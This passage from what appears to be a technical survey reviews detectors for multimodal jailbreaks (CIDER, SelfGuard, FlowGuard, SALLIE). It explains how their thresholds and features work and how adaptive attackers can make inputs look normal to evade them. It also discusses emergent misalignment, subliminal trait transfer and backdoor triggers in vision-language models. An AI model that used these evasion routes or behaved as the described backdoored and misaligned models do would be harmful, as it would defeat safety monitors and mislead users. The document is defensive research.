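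Xu and colleagues set the threshold τ so that 95% of ordinary photos would pass when paired with harmful queries. CIDER therefore tests for tampered images, not harmful requests. If someone pairs a harmful request with an untouched photo, CIDER should let it through, and the model itself has to refuse.

In the main test, CIDER detected 79.69% of 800 attack pairs, which combined 160 harmful queries with five images each. The attack success rate fell from 60% to 0% on LLaVA-v1.5-7B and from 57% to 9% on MiniGPT4. Since no attacks succeeded on LLaVA, the fifth or so of pairs that CIDER missed must have been ones that would have failed on that model anyway. CIDER also detected 93.87% of images from a different optimisation method. It added about one second per input.

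CIDER lowered scores on MM-Vet's harmless questions by about 30%. Weng, Xu and colleagues (2024) found losses of 14% to 51% across six models in *MMJ-Bench*, a comparison of defences that shares two authors with CIDER. CIDER passes unflagged inputs to the model unchanged, so the lost points must come mainly from harmless questions it blocked, and it must have blocked far more than 5% of them.

The way Xu and colleagues chose the threshold may explain this. They calibrated it on photos unrelated to the query, so cleaning could remove little that was relevant. MM-Vet questions are about the image, and cleaning can blur the object a question refers to, which lowers the similarity just as removing an attack would.

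CIDER is poorly suited to images that contain legible writing. Denoising removes faint, irregular changes to pixels but leaves clear black letters on a white background, so the similarity CIDER measures should hardly change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Blind, Not Weak* about rendered text, which contains no optimised noise to remove. Xu and colleagues designed CIDER only for optimised images and suggest text recognition software for images that contain writing.

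### SelfGuard: comparing an image with the question

*SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares the image with the typed question directly and treats a poor fit between them as a warning sign. CIDER, by contrast, starts from the observation that an attack image is unusually close to a harmful query. Both can be right because they concern different attacks. CIDER addresses optimised images that accompany a harmful typed request, while SelfGuard's signal suits attacks such as FigStep, which put the harmful request in the image and keep the typed text innocuous.

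SelfGuard is trained on 239 harmless image-question pairs and altered copies of them. To create mismatches, the researchers swapped in a question from another pair for half of the pairs. For a quarter, they used a language model to replace the main things named in the question, and for the rest, they blacked out half the image. They made two more sets of altered pairs, one with harmful concepts inserted into the image and question, and one with role-play instructions and distracting words.

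From these, SelfGuard learns three scores:

- The mismatch score is a small classifier's estimate of the probability that the image and question don't belong together.
- The concept score starts from how strongly the image and the question each resemble 13 categories of harmful content. A small network learns to reproduce the usual pattern for harmless pairs, and the score is its error on the new pair.
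- The format score is higher when a pair is closer to versions with manipulative instructions than to harmless rewordings.

SelfGuard adds the scores using weights it learned in training, and flags the input if the total exceeds a threshold:

E = α · mismatch + β · format + γ · concept

Suppose each weight is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.7. A harmless pair that scores 0.9 on mismatch and 0.2 on each of the other two measures has a weighted total of 0.65 and passes. An attack that scores 0.7 on mismatch and 0.6 and 0.5 on the others totals 0.9, so SelfGuard flags it even though its mismatch score is lower.

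Jing and colleagues tested SelfGuard on MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and JailBreakV-28K, a large collection of jailbreaks with images. The harmless inputs were 218 MM-Vet questions not used in training. The table shows the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless input. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

| Scores used | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | JailBreakV-28K |
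|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch only | 0.875 | 0.905 | 0.916 |
| Concept only | 0.914 | 0.846 | 0.782 |
| Format only | 0.854 | 0.791 | 0.825 |
| All three | 0.977 | 0.982 | 0.977 |

Mismatch was the best single score on two of the three sets, so it carries information about these attacks. The combination was much better and also beat JailDAM, the strongest earlier detector, which scored between 0.947 and 0.961. SelfGuard also did well on optimised images, with AUROCs from 0.964 to 0.999, although it had not trained on any.

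These results may overstate how well SelfGuard recognises harm. The attacks come from jailbreak collections and the harmless inputs from an ordinary question set, so a detector could do well by recognising which dataset an input came from. As a control, the researchers rendered harmless questions as images in FigStep's style. SelfGuard scored 0.998 on this test, while JailDAM scored 0.545. But every harmless image came with the same typed instruction, and FigStep normally uses a different fixed instruction. Unless the researchers made the two identical, a detector could separate the groups from the instructions alone.

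### False alarms from SelfGuard

Even when a detector has a high AUROC, an operator may have to choose between missed attacks and false alarms. Jing and colleagues report SelfGuard's precision and recall at five thresholds, and the figures are consistent with a test of 218 attacks and 218 harmless inputs. At a threshold of 0.45, SelfGuard caught 200 attacks and wrongly flagged 12 harmless inputs, a false positive rate of 5.5%. Raising the threshold to 0.50 reduced the false alarms to 2 but also reduced the attacks caught to 150. Catching all 218 attacks meant flagging at least 38 harmless inputs, or 17%.

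SelfGuard trains without real attacks but uses some from MM-SafetyBench to choose its operating threshold. An operator facing a new kind of attack would have no examples of it and might choose a worse threshold.

Harmless inputs that look unusual cause more false alarms. When the researchers made MM-Vet questions longer, more complex or more like templates, SelfGuard flagged 20.18% of them and JailDAM flagged 34.86%. In another test, SelfGuard flagged 18.35% of harmless questions containing words associated with danger and 6.88% of harmless role-play requests.

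SelfGuard flagged only 8 of 218 harmless pairs (3.67%) in which the image and question were loosely related. This is surprisingly low for a detector trained to treat mismatched pairs as suspicious. It may be because a mismatch alone is not enough to push the combined score over the threshold. The test pairs may also have been less mismatched than the shuffled pairs used in training.

### Comparing a recording with its transcript

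For audio, *Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, 2025) proposes transcribing a recording, assessing the recording and the transcript separately for safety, and treating different decisions as a sign of possible manipulation. For example, if the model would refuse the transcript but answer the recording, something in the sound may have made it less likely to refuse.

The second assessment and the transcription both add computation to each request, so Kumar and colleagues suggest running the check only on high-risk content. They left its evaluation to future work, and no later evaluation seems to have appeared. *AEGIS* (2026) tests a defence that first transcribes speech with the recogniser Whisper, but that defence does not use the transcript to flag recordings on which two decisions disagree.

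Speech recognition has older examples of this approach, built to detect attacks that aim to produce a false transcript. *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a detector that runs several recognisers on one recording and compares their transcripts. It first converts the words to a phonetic code, so that harmless spelling differences count for less. *WaveGuard* (2021) instead compares transcripts of the original recording and a transformed copy, much as CIDER compares an image with a cleaned version. An attacker who knew about the defence could evade simple transformations with small, inaudible changes. Transformations that keep mainly what people can hear were more robust and forced the attacker to make audible changes.

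These precedents don't show that comparing safety decisions would work for audio language models. In VoxSafeBench, Gemini 3 Pro made different decisions on the typed and spoken versions of at least 9.6% of harmful English requests, although nobody had manipulated the inputs. Some differences are also desirable, such as extra caution in response to a child's voice, which a transcript leaves out.

The comparison would also miss attacks that work in both forms. In the same benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash's refusal rates for typed and spoken English jailbreaks add up to about 65%, so at least a third of the jailbreaks must have succeeded in both forms. If the transcript is accurate, the two decisions on such a jailbreak would agree, and the detector would not flag it.

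### Why a mismatch is weak evidence of harm

Mismatch is a better sign of manipulation when harmless pairs are supposed to match, as pictures and their captions are. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) uses it to find poisoned image-caption pairs that an attacker has planted in a model's training data. An image-captioning model writes a new caption for each picture, and the detector compares how well the old and new captions fit the picture. A poor fit is a reason to inspect the pair.

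People talking to an assistant don't have to send text that matches the image. Someone may send a photo of a rash and type "should I worry?", or change the subject while an old screenshot is still attached. A photo of a sticky note with "do what this says" typed beside it has the same structure as many typographic attacks, because the image and text have little content in common and the request is only in the image.

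The image and text in a harmful pair often match. For example, a picture of a particular lock fits a request for help breaking into a neighbour's house. This makes SIUO a harder test, since its images and texts are dangerous only in combination. SelfGuard's AUROC on SIUO was 0.854, so a random harmless input scored above a random dangerous one about 15% of the time. The next best detector reached 0.657.

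Attackers may also use matching images for reasons other than avoiding detection. Weng and colleagues describe attacks that generate pictures relevant to the harmful query, and in Chen and colleagues' tests, related pictures made attacks on Qwen3-VL-8B more successful. On that model, a mismatch detector would be less likely to flag the more effective images. Jing and colleagues did not test attackers who adjust both the image and the text to avoid SelfGuard, so their results provide little evidence about how long the mismatch signal would remain useful once attackers knew about it.

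## Detecting manipulation by comparing predictions with and without each input

A detector can also check how each input changes the answer a model is about to give. Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, introduced FlowGuard, which gives a vision-language model the text alone, the image alone, and then both. They hypothesize that in a harmless request, the text and the image support compatible answers, and together they make the model more certain. An attack should disturb this pattern, even if the text and the image each look harmless.

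### Three runs, one token each

In the text-only run, the model gets the user's question without the image. In the image-only run, it gets the image with a fixed neutral prompt, "Describe this image", because it needs some instruction to respond to. The joint run uses the original question and image. From each run, FlowGuard records only the model's probability distribution over the first token of its response.

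The first token often shows whether the model is about to refuse or comply, so later ones add little. Monitoring ten tokens raised FlowGuard's AUROC only from 0.942 to 0.948, but increased the time per input from 1.3 to 12.8 seconds.

The model answers different questions in the text-only and image-only runs, though. If someone asks how many dogs are in a photo, the text-only response may begin with a number and the image-only description with "The", so the two predictions differ even though nothing is wrong. Rewording the neutral prompt barely changed FlowGuard's scores, but every version was still a general question about the image.

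### The four features

FlowGuard compares the distributions using three standard quantities. In the formulas below, p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that distributions P and Q assign to token x, and base-2 logarithms give results in bits.

- Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is: H(P) = −∑ p(x) log₂ p(x). It is 0 when one token is certain and about 1.58 when three tokens are equally likely.
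- Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how badly Q predicts tokens that actually follow P: D(P‖Q) = ∑ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x)). It is 0 when the two are identical and has no upper limit. Swapping P and Q usually changes the result.
- Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, M = (P + Q)/2: JSD(P, Q) = ½D(P‖M) + ½D(Q‖M). It ranges from 0 to 1, and the order doesn't matter.

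If T, V and J are the text-only, image-only and joint distributions, FlowGuard's four features are:

Visual uniqueness: U_v = D(J‖T)

Text uniqueness: U_t = D(J‖V)

Redundancy: R = 1 − JSD(T, V)

Synergy: S = (H(T) + H(V))/2 − H(J)

Visual uniqueness is high when adding the image moves the prediction far from the text-only prediction, and text uniqueness is the same measure with the inputs swapped. Redundancy is high when the two single-input predictions agree. Synergy is positive when the prediction is more certain with both inputs than it is, on average, with one.

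The names come from partial information decomposition, a branch of information theory. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) uses it to divide predictive information into what both modalities share, what only one carries, and what only their combination provides. Yeon and colleagues consider exact calculation impractical for a large model's predictions, so FlowGuard uses the names for simpler measures.

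Suppose a model has only three possible first tokens. The table compares a conflicting case with a harmless one, such as a photo of a cat with the question "What is this?", where the first token stands for "cat".

| | Conflicting case | Harmless case |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) |
| Image only | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) |
| Both | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) |
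| Visual uniqueness (bits) | 2.10 | 0.79 |
| Text uniqueness (bits) | 2.10 | 0.05 |
| Redundancy | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Synergy (bits) | 0 | 0.68 |

In the conflicting case, visual uniqueness is 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.8) + 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.1) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.1) = −0.3 + 2.4 + 0 = 2.1 bits, and text uniqueness is also 2.1 bits. The average of the two single-input distributions is (0.45, 0.1, 0.45), which gives a Jensen-Shannon divergence of about 0.45 and a redundancy of about 0.55. The two single-input distributions and the distribution with both inputs each have an entropy of 0.92 bits, so synergy is 0.

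That zero is surprising because the joint run favours a token that neither input favoured alone, which in everyday language would be a clear case of synergy. But FlowGuard's measure depends only on how certain each prediction is, not on which token it favours, so it can't detect the switch, although the uniqueness terms do.

A harmless question could produce the same numbers. Asked the colour of a car, a model might guess "red" from the text alone, begin a description with "The" from the photo alone, and answer "blue" when given both. FlowGuard can't treat any one value as a sign of attack, so it has to learn which combinations of the four values are common in ordinary use.

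### Learning what is normal

To learn this, FlowGuard uses an Isolation Forest, an algorithm that finds unusual examples by seeing how easily random cuts separate them from the rest. Each of its 100 trees picks a feature and a cutting point at random, divides the training examples, and repeats the process on each part. An unusual input usually ends up alone after only a few cuts. Its anomaly score is

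s = 2^(−h/c)

where h is the average number of cuts needed to isolate the input and c is the number expected for a dataset of that size. When h equals c, the score is 0.5, which is FlowGuard's threshold. An input that needs only half as many cuts scores 0.71, and FlowGuard blocks it.

Yeon and colleagues trained a separate forest for each model on 10,000 harmless pairs from VQAv2, a collection of questions about everyday photos, though about 2,000 would have been enough. The training data contained no attacks, which was an advantage. When the researchers instead trained a classifier on the same four features with attacks from MM-SafetyBench, it reached an AUROC of 0.982 on that benchmark but only 0.612 and 0.558 on two others.

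### Results on nine attacks

The main tests used LLaVA-1.5-7B and nine published attacks: three that change only the text, three that change only the image, and three that change both. The table gives attack success rates for requests from MM-SafetyBench, averaged over the three attacks of each kind.

| Defence | Plain harmful requests (%) | Text attacks (%) | Image attacks (%) | Combined attacks (%) |
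|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 54.6 | 63.7 | 92.6 |
| UniGuard | 14.8 | 41.8 | 53.3 | 78.0 |
| CIDER | 32.6 | 49.0 | 13.2 | 23.0 |
| MirrorCheck | 31.9 | 48.8 | 14.6 | 24.7 |
| ECSO | 10.4 | 52.6 | 8.1 | 13.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 6.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 13.5 |
| FlowGuard | 3.2 | 11.7 | 6.6 | 8.7 |

The tested version of UniGuard adds a written safety instruction. MirrorCheck captions the image, generates a new image from the caption and compares the two. ECSO has the model check its own response for harm and, if necessary, answer again from a caption instead of the image. Llama Guard 4 is a separate classifier for harmful content.

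A blocked input counts as safe in these results, so a detector that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of 0%. The rates also depend on how often each attack works without a defence. FlowGuard passes unflagged inputs to the model unchanged, so dividing the success rate with FlowGuard by the rate without it gives the share of otherwise successful attacks that it missed. That share was about 21% for text attacks, 10% for image attacks and 9% for combined attacks.

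FlowGuard therefore lets through about twice as many text attacks as attacks of other kinds. This is probably because the joint prediction can depend mostly on the manipulated text and little on the image, which leaves less unusual interaction to detect. Llama Guard 4 did better on these attacks, and Yeon and colleagues suggest combining FlowGuard with a defence designed for text.

FlowGuard also worked on other models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma 3 4B gave results similar to LLaVA's. On a version of Llama 3.1 70B with an added image encoder, the nine attacks succeeded 7.9% of the time on average, compared with about 9.0% on LLaVA. The rate was 10.4% on GPT-4.1-mini, whose API returned only the 20 most probable tokens. An operator can therefore use FlowGuard without a model's weights, but needs an API that returns token probabilities. None of these models is recent, and the results may not carry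 over to models that reason at length before answering.

The overall AUROC is 0.942, and results range from about 0.90 for the hardest text attack to 0.97 for plain harmful requests. The overall figure may be slightly optimistic, because FlowGuard's Isolation Forest has AUROCs of only 0.915, 0.878 and 0.885 on the three attack benchmarks in the paper's comparison of classifiers.

### False alarms and running time

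FlowGuard's reported false positive rate is 2.4% across three sets of harmless questions. The average loss of accuracy on these sets is also 2.4 percentage points, which suggests that the real rate is higher, because blocking a question lowers accuracy only if the model would have answered it correctly. On VizWiz, a set of often blurry photos taken by blind people, LLaVA answered 56.2% of the questions correctly without FlowGuard and 53.8% with it. If FlowGuard blocked questions regardless of whether LLaVA would get them right, it must have blocked about 4% of them.

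The threshold tests have another inconsistency. With one threshold, the false positive rate was 1.3% and the attack success rate was 11.4%. With a stricter one, the rates were 5.2% and 9.5%. The default threshold's false positive rate, 2.4%, falls between these, so its attack success rate should too, but the paper reports 8.2%. Changing the threshold on the same scores can't lower both rates at once, so the runs probably differed in some other way. FlowGuard would still compare well with the other defences if its real rates were a percentage point or two higher.

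On the same hardware, FlowGuard took 1.3 seconds per input, UniGuard 1.1, Llama Guard 4 2.3, MirrorCheck 4.5 and CIDER 8.5, excluding the time to generate the answer. CIDER's developers measured a delay of only about one second, so FlowGuard's sixfold speed advantage over CIDER may come partly from how Yeon and colleagues implemented CIDER. Their version also cut FigStep's success rate from 84.0% to 15.6%, although cleaning an image should leave legible writing nearly unchanged. It may have done this by blocking too many inputs in general, since LLaVA's accuracy on VizWiz fell to 35.2%.

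### Disagreement alone was a poor signal

Yeon and colleagues tested each feature separately and found that synergy alone had an AUROC above 0.88 on all three attack benchmarks. Redundancy had an AUROC of only about 0.32 on the benchmark VLSU, which is below chance, so it usually ranked harmful pairs as more normal than harmless ones. Low redundancy should have been enough to detect the attacks if they made the text and the image conflict.

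*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) is a hard case for an alarm that triggers when text-only and image-only predictions disagree. It contains 8,187 pairs of real images and written queries, and people rated the image, the text and the combination separately. In some pairs, the image and text are each safe alone but unsafe together. A model wrote each query to fit its image, so the two are usually about the same thing, which probably explains why the text-only and image-only predictions didn't conflict.

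Checking each part for harm wouldn't solve the problem either. Palaskar and colleagues asked models to classify image-text pairs as safe, borderline or unsafe. The models were right about 90% of the time when the image, the text and the combination were all unsafe, but only 20% to 55% of the time when only the combination was unsafe. In 34% of their errors on combinations, they had classified both the image and the text correctly.

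Removing features one at a time also showed that synergy matters. Without it, the AUROC fell by 0.110 on VLSU and by 0.125 on another attack benchmark, VLSafe. Visual uniqueness mattered most on VizWiz, where removing it lowered the AUROC by 0.150. Blurry photos can change a model's certainty even when nobody has manipulated the input, and this feature seems to help FlowGuard account for this.

Synergy may partly reflect how unusual a question is, rather than whether it is dangerous. The forest was trained on short questions about everyday photos, and a model may be less certain how to begin its answer to almost anything else. Accuracy fell by only 2.6 points on MOSSBench, whose questions are harmless but sound sensitive, which counts against this explanation. VLSU's safe pairs would be a better test, since they resemble the unsafe ones in style. Yeon and colleagues list them among their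 harmless test data, but report accuracy only for VQAv2, VizWiz and MOSSBench.

A simpler detector could skip the single-input runs and use only the model's confidence when it has both inputs. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) tested confidence in the first token as a signal for image jailbreaks on an older LLaVA model. The signal was usable, but its results were weaker on MM-SafetyBench than on text jailbreaks. In Yeon and colleagues' tests, a detector that used only this confidence let 55.4% of attacks succeed and wrongly flagged 14.5% of harmless inputs. One that used only the entropy of the joint prediction did about as badly, at 58.7% and 13.8%. Synergy is the average entropy of the two single-input predictions minus this joint entropy, so the single-input runs must supply much of the useful information.

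### Attackers who know about FlowGuard

Yeon and colleagues ran two adaptive tests. In the first, the attacker knew how FlowGuard worked, had full access to the model, and tried to make the four features look normal while still getting a harmful response. The table shows the results as the attacker put more weight on looking normal, with attack success rates measured before any blocking.

| Effort to look normal | Attack success rate (%) | FlowGuard's AUROC |
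|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 0.962 |
| Low | 88.2 | 0.918 |
| Medium | 42.1 | 0.781 |
| High | 6.8 | 0.518 |

Hiding the attack completely also made it fail. Yeon and colleagues conclude that an attack can't both evade detection and succeed, but the medium setting doesn't fully support this. They count attacks at that setting as detected because the average anomaly score was 0.61, above the threshold of 0.5. But an AUROC of 0.781 means that a random attack scored below a random harmless input about 22% of the time. With a false positive rate of 2.4%, FlowGuard would have to miss at least 19% of those attacks. The paper doesn't report how many of the missed attacks would have produced harmful responses, and even a small share would be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

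The second test checked whether an attacker could fool FlowGuard by making the text and the image agree. It used 200 attacks on LLaVA in which both inputs favoured the same opening words. These attacks succeeded 86.4% of the time without a defence and 11.2% with FlowGuard. Average synergy was −0.31 for the attacks, compared with +0.42 for harmless inputs, because the predictions still differed in the probabilities of other tokens.

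The attackers in the second test prepared the text and the image separately and did not try to keep synergy normal. In the first test, they aimed for the average harmless input rather than working against the Isolation Forest's actual score. The paper reports no results for settings between medium and high, where an attack might have become hard to detect while still working fairly often. An attacker might also delay the harmful part of a response. Checking three tokens instead of one caught another 2.1% of the attacks that had evaded FlowGuard, but none of the attacks in that check was designed to exploit the delay. Conversations with several turns or several images are also untested.

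### Reading hidden states without comparing modalities

A detector can use the model's hidden states without comparing modalities. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) runs the model once on the complete input and reads the hidden states at the last position. At each of several layers, it finds the stored, labeled examples with the most similar hidden states and calculates what share of them are attacks. It averages these shares across the layers and flags the input if the average reaches a threshold.

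Suppose SALLIE looks up five neighbours at each of three layers, and 4, 5 and 3 of them are attacks. The shares are 0.8, 1.0 and 0.6, which average 0.8. With a threshold of 0.65, SALLIE flags the input.

SALLIE needs access to hidden states, so it works only on models that the operator runs. Unlike FlowGuard, it also needs examples of attacks. Azov and colleagues used about 20,000 attacks and 45,000 harmless inputs. But SALLIE covers both jailbreaks and prompt injections, whereas Yeon and colleagues tested FlowGuard only on harmful requests and jailbreaks.

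The table shows how SALLIE and several other detectors did on 1,559 attacks and 1,060 harmless inputs. RCS-KCD also compares hidden states with labelled examples, but transforms them first. HiddenDetect measures how far hidden states are from those of harmless inputs. JailGuard makes altered copies of an input and checks whether the model's responses to them differ, so it tests consistency within a modality. GPT-4.1-mini judges whether the input is an attack.

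| Detector | Text jailbreaks missed (%) | Text injections missed (%) | Image jailbreaks missed (%) | Image injections missed (%) | False positives, text (%) | False positives, images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | 12 | 80 | 61 | 44 | 8 | 13 |
| HiddenDetect | 17 | 70 | 100 | 91 | 2 | 0 |
| RCS-KCD on Phi-3.5 | 17 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 32 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 7 | 1 | 33 | 23 | 0 | 0.2 |
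| SALLIE on Gemma 3 | 20 | 25 | 24 | 32 | 6 | 0 |
| SALLIE on Phi-3.5 | 39 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 11 |

No detector was best at everything. SALLIE on Phi-3.5 caught every image attack but flagged 11% of the harmless images. Azov and colleagues then used settings chosen to suit two models and adjusted only the threshold for Phi-3.5. This version missed 2.5% of the image attacks and had no false positives on 460 harmless images. SALLIE did worse on text, where asking GPT-4.1-mini worked much better.

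On Gemma 3, SALLIE caught 99% of the image injections from one source but missed all 140 from another, a failure that its average scores obscure. The missed injections used a style of rendered text that was not in the detector's training data. The Phi-3.5 version caught every injection from both sources. A detector tuned on one model, or on one kind of image, may not work on another.

Neither paper compares FlowGuard with SALLIE, and their results come from different attacks and models. Yeon and colleagues trained an Isolation Forest directly on LLaVA's final hidden states, and it performed much worse than FlowGuard. Combined attacks on MM-SafetyBench requests succeeded 48.9% of the time against the Isolation Forest, compared with 8.7% against FlowGuard. But the Isolation Forest used only the last layer and was trained without attacks. SALLIE's results suggest that a detector can get much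 more from hidden states when it is trained on labelled attacks and uses suitable layers. It is unclear whether comparing modalities would improve such a detector.

### What the harmless examples look like

Detector rankings also depend heavily on the harmless inputs. When these were ordinary image questions, HiddenDetect's AUROC was 0.810 with a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.967 with a 13-billion-parameter one. It fell to 0.170 and 0.592 on Jing and colleagues' control, where the harmless questions were written in images. Much of its apparent success must have come from recognising that an image contained a written request.

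FlowGuard could have the same weakness. It scored about 0.95 on FigStep, but none of its three harmless test sets is made up of requests written in images. With a harmless photographed note, as with a typographic attack, the answer depends almost entirely on the image rather than the typed text. Before relying on FlowGuard, an operator whose users send screenshots and photographed notes should include many of these images in FlowGuard's training data and measure false positives on a separate set of them.

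## Testing misaligned and backdoored models in more than one modality

Input detectors rely on the model behaving well when nobody has tampered with its input. If the model's training has gone wrong, an ordinary photo or question may bring out bad behaviour. The auditor then has to test the model itself, and a test in one modality may miss bad behaviour that a test in another would reveal.

### A model trained on harmful answers about faces

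Training a model on harmful answers in one narrow area can make it behave badly in others, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In the original example, a model trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) tests whether this happens in vision-language models and how well typed questions reveal it.

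The researchers paired about 1,800 face photos with questions that invite racial stereotypes, such as whether a teenager is already involved in street crime, and with answers that supply the stereotype. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on 1,500 examples by training a LoRA adapter, which adds small matrices to the model's existing ones, instead of changing all of the model's weights. They used adapter ranks from 8 to 256. A higher rank gives the adapter more parameters, so training can change the model more.

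One test set had 150 typed prompts on general knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, and the other had 250 everyday photos with questions about them. Neither set was about racial stereotypes. The model answered each item three times, and a judging model, GLM-4.6V, scored each answer from 0 (no misalignment) to 100 (the most severe). Gulati and Raval kept the highest of the three scores for each item and averaged these over each set.

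At rank 128, the model scored 41.19 on the typed prompts and 70.71 on the photos. At rank 8, it scored 1.19 and 39.12. The judge's instructions reserve scores below 10 for cosmetic problems, so an auditor who used only the typed prompts would have passed the rank-8 model. Its typed-prompt score was about as low as the original model's 1.37 on the photos. The same auditor would have caught the rank-128 model but underestimated the problem.

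Photos produced higher scores than typed prompts at every rank, but the exact sizes of these gaps are less certain. Keeping the worst of three answers raises the scores, and the plain average for the rank-128 model on photos was 55.23. The paper also gives 39.12, with the same margin of error, for a model whose training data was only 10% harmful, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

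### A gap in coverage, not a test of consistency

Gulati and Raval's typed prompts and photo questions were about different things, so the results show a difference in coverage, with one set of tests finding behaviour that another missed. Matched inputs would be needed to show that the model would answer the same question differently in another modality.

The judge's instructions also count misdescribing the image as a possible sign of misalignment, which gave it more reasons to assign a high score when there was a photo. In one example, the model described a skydiving scene that had nothing to do with the photo, and the judge gave it 95. Part of the gap could therefore come from the model getting worse at describing pictures. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) proposes a stricter definition of emergent misalignment, under which both the prompt and the harmful content must lie outside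 the training domain and the behaviour must have genuinely changed. Some of the fine-tuned model's answers about everyday photos might not meet this definition, because they were stereotypes, which it had learned to produce.

Another explanation is that the photo questions were more like the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned text models on harmful data and measured how far 822 ordinary prompts were from that data in the original model's hidden states. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Changing only the format, by rewriting advice as code or code as advice, reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. Every training example in the faces experiment included a photo, so adding any photo to a test question might bring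 it closer to the training data.

A fairer experiment would train one model on harmful text answers and another on the same material with images, then test both on matched questions with and without images. If each model behaved worst in the format it was trained on, similarity to the training data would be the likely cause. If both behaved worse with images, the images would seem to weaken alignment.

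### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning is harder to notice in training data than racist answers about faces, because a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model through data that never mentions the trait. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trait learned this way from text also affects images.

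Researchers instructed Qwen3-VL-8B to love something, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model on 100,000 of these lists. The training data contained no images, and the image encoder stayed unchanged. The experiment covered 35 animals, colours, patterns, art styles and objects.

The researchers first compared the hidden states of each student and the original model on 160 unrelated images. They measured how far each student's average hidden state had moved towards images of its trait. For a cat student, a shift of 100% would equal the distance between images of other animals and images of cats. Of 56 students, 53 moved towards their trait, by an average of 5.4% for animals and colours and 23.8% for patterns.

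They then used the students as the text encoder of an image generator, Qwen-Image. On prompts that left the animal open, the share of images showing the student's animal rose by 4.2 to 9.4 percentage points, with a different prompt for most animals. Colours and art styles appeared less than 1 point more often, and patterns appeared slightly less often. So an internal shift doesn't always show up in the images. Amjith and colleagues trace the difference to a roughly constant vector that training adds at every token. A change spread over the whole prompt can affect which animal appears, but a colour depends mostly on one word, such as "dress".

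Students' images reflected the topic their teacher was given, but not the teacher's attitude towards it. As controls, the researchers trained students on numbers from teachers told to hate a trait or just to think about it, and the internal shift was similar to the one in students whose teachers loved it. Students of cat-hating teachers also generated more cats, though the increase was smaller than for students of cat-loving teachers. In text, attitude sometimes carried over, and students named crimson as their favourite colour in 65% of answers if their teacher loved it and 3% if their teacher hated it. Attitude mostly didn't carry over for cats, which students named as an animal they loved in 42% of answers if their teacher loved cats and 39% if their teacher hated them.

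A consistency check would compare a student's answers about a photo with its answers about a matching description. Neither image test does this, because one examines hidden states and the other starts from a typed prompt.

The traits were easier to detect in the weights than in the generated images. Amjith and colleagues compared each student's weight changes with the directions that represent 12,688 English words in the original model. The student's trait ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them, even when the trait was a colour that barely affected the images. The method also separated 54 students with traits from 10 neutral ones with an AUROC of at least 0.998. But it requires the weights of both the student and the original model, and a hidden goal may not correspond to a single word or phrase.

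Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, passed preferences through images. They trained one teacher to choose a particular animal from pairs of photos and a control teacher to choose that animal half the time. Both teachers then counted shapes in drawings and wrote numbers from a range that depended on the count. The researchers trained one student on each teacher's numbers, using the same 8,000 drawings for both.

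When Qwen2.5-VL-3B students chose among six animals, the biased teacher's student picked the panda 40.4% of the time and the control student 30.5%. This gap of 9.9 points was the largest in the study, and it fell to 1.6 when the teachers sampled their numbers randomly. For facial features such as beards, most of the differences were not distinguishable from zero. Comparing the biased student with chance (16.7%) instead of the control would more than double the apparent effect. Since both the training data and the test contained images, this experiment doesn't show a trait crossing from text to images.

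### Backdoors and their triggers

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone trains a model to show only when the input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase or visual pattern. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor.

*BackdoorVLM* (2025) compares twelve attacks on two open models, with triggers in text, images or both. The backdoors make a model do one of five things:

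- refuse a harmless request
- add the attacker's text to a normal answer
- comply with a harmful request
- call one thing by another's name
- describe a completely different picture

With about 1% of the training data poisoned, text triggers worked at least 97.6% of the time for every behaviour except swapping names, where success ranged from 18.2% to 77.5%. Image triggers were much less reliable, with some almost always working and others never.

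Even when the attacker trained a model on text and image triggers together, the text usually had most of the effect. For the first three behaviours, the text alone worked at least 98.3% of the time and the image alone at most 3.6%. *When One Modality Rules Them All* (2026) found a similar imbalance in image generators.

Matched questions can miss a backdoor because the tester doesn't know the trigger, and a thousand questions without it could all get consistent, harmless answers. If a matched pair happened to include a text trigger, the typed version might set off the backdoor while an image of the same words did not, which would be a striking disagreement. But a text backdoor may also respond to other modalities. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Skin*, found that an attacker with full access to a model can set off a text backdoor through an image.

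### Looking for hidden associations without the trigger

Training a model to say "dog" whenever a trigger appears can also make "dog" slightly more likely in general. A clear picture of something else usually hides this tendency. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluProbe*, expose it by adding noise to the picture and changing how the model picks its words. Each possible word gets a new score:

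new score = (1 + λ) × score with noisy picture − λ × score with clear picture

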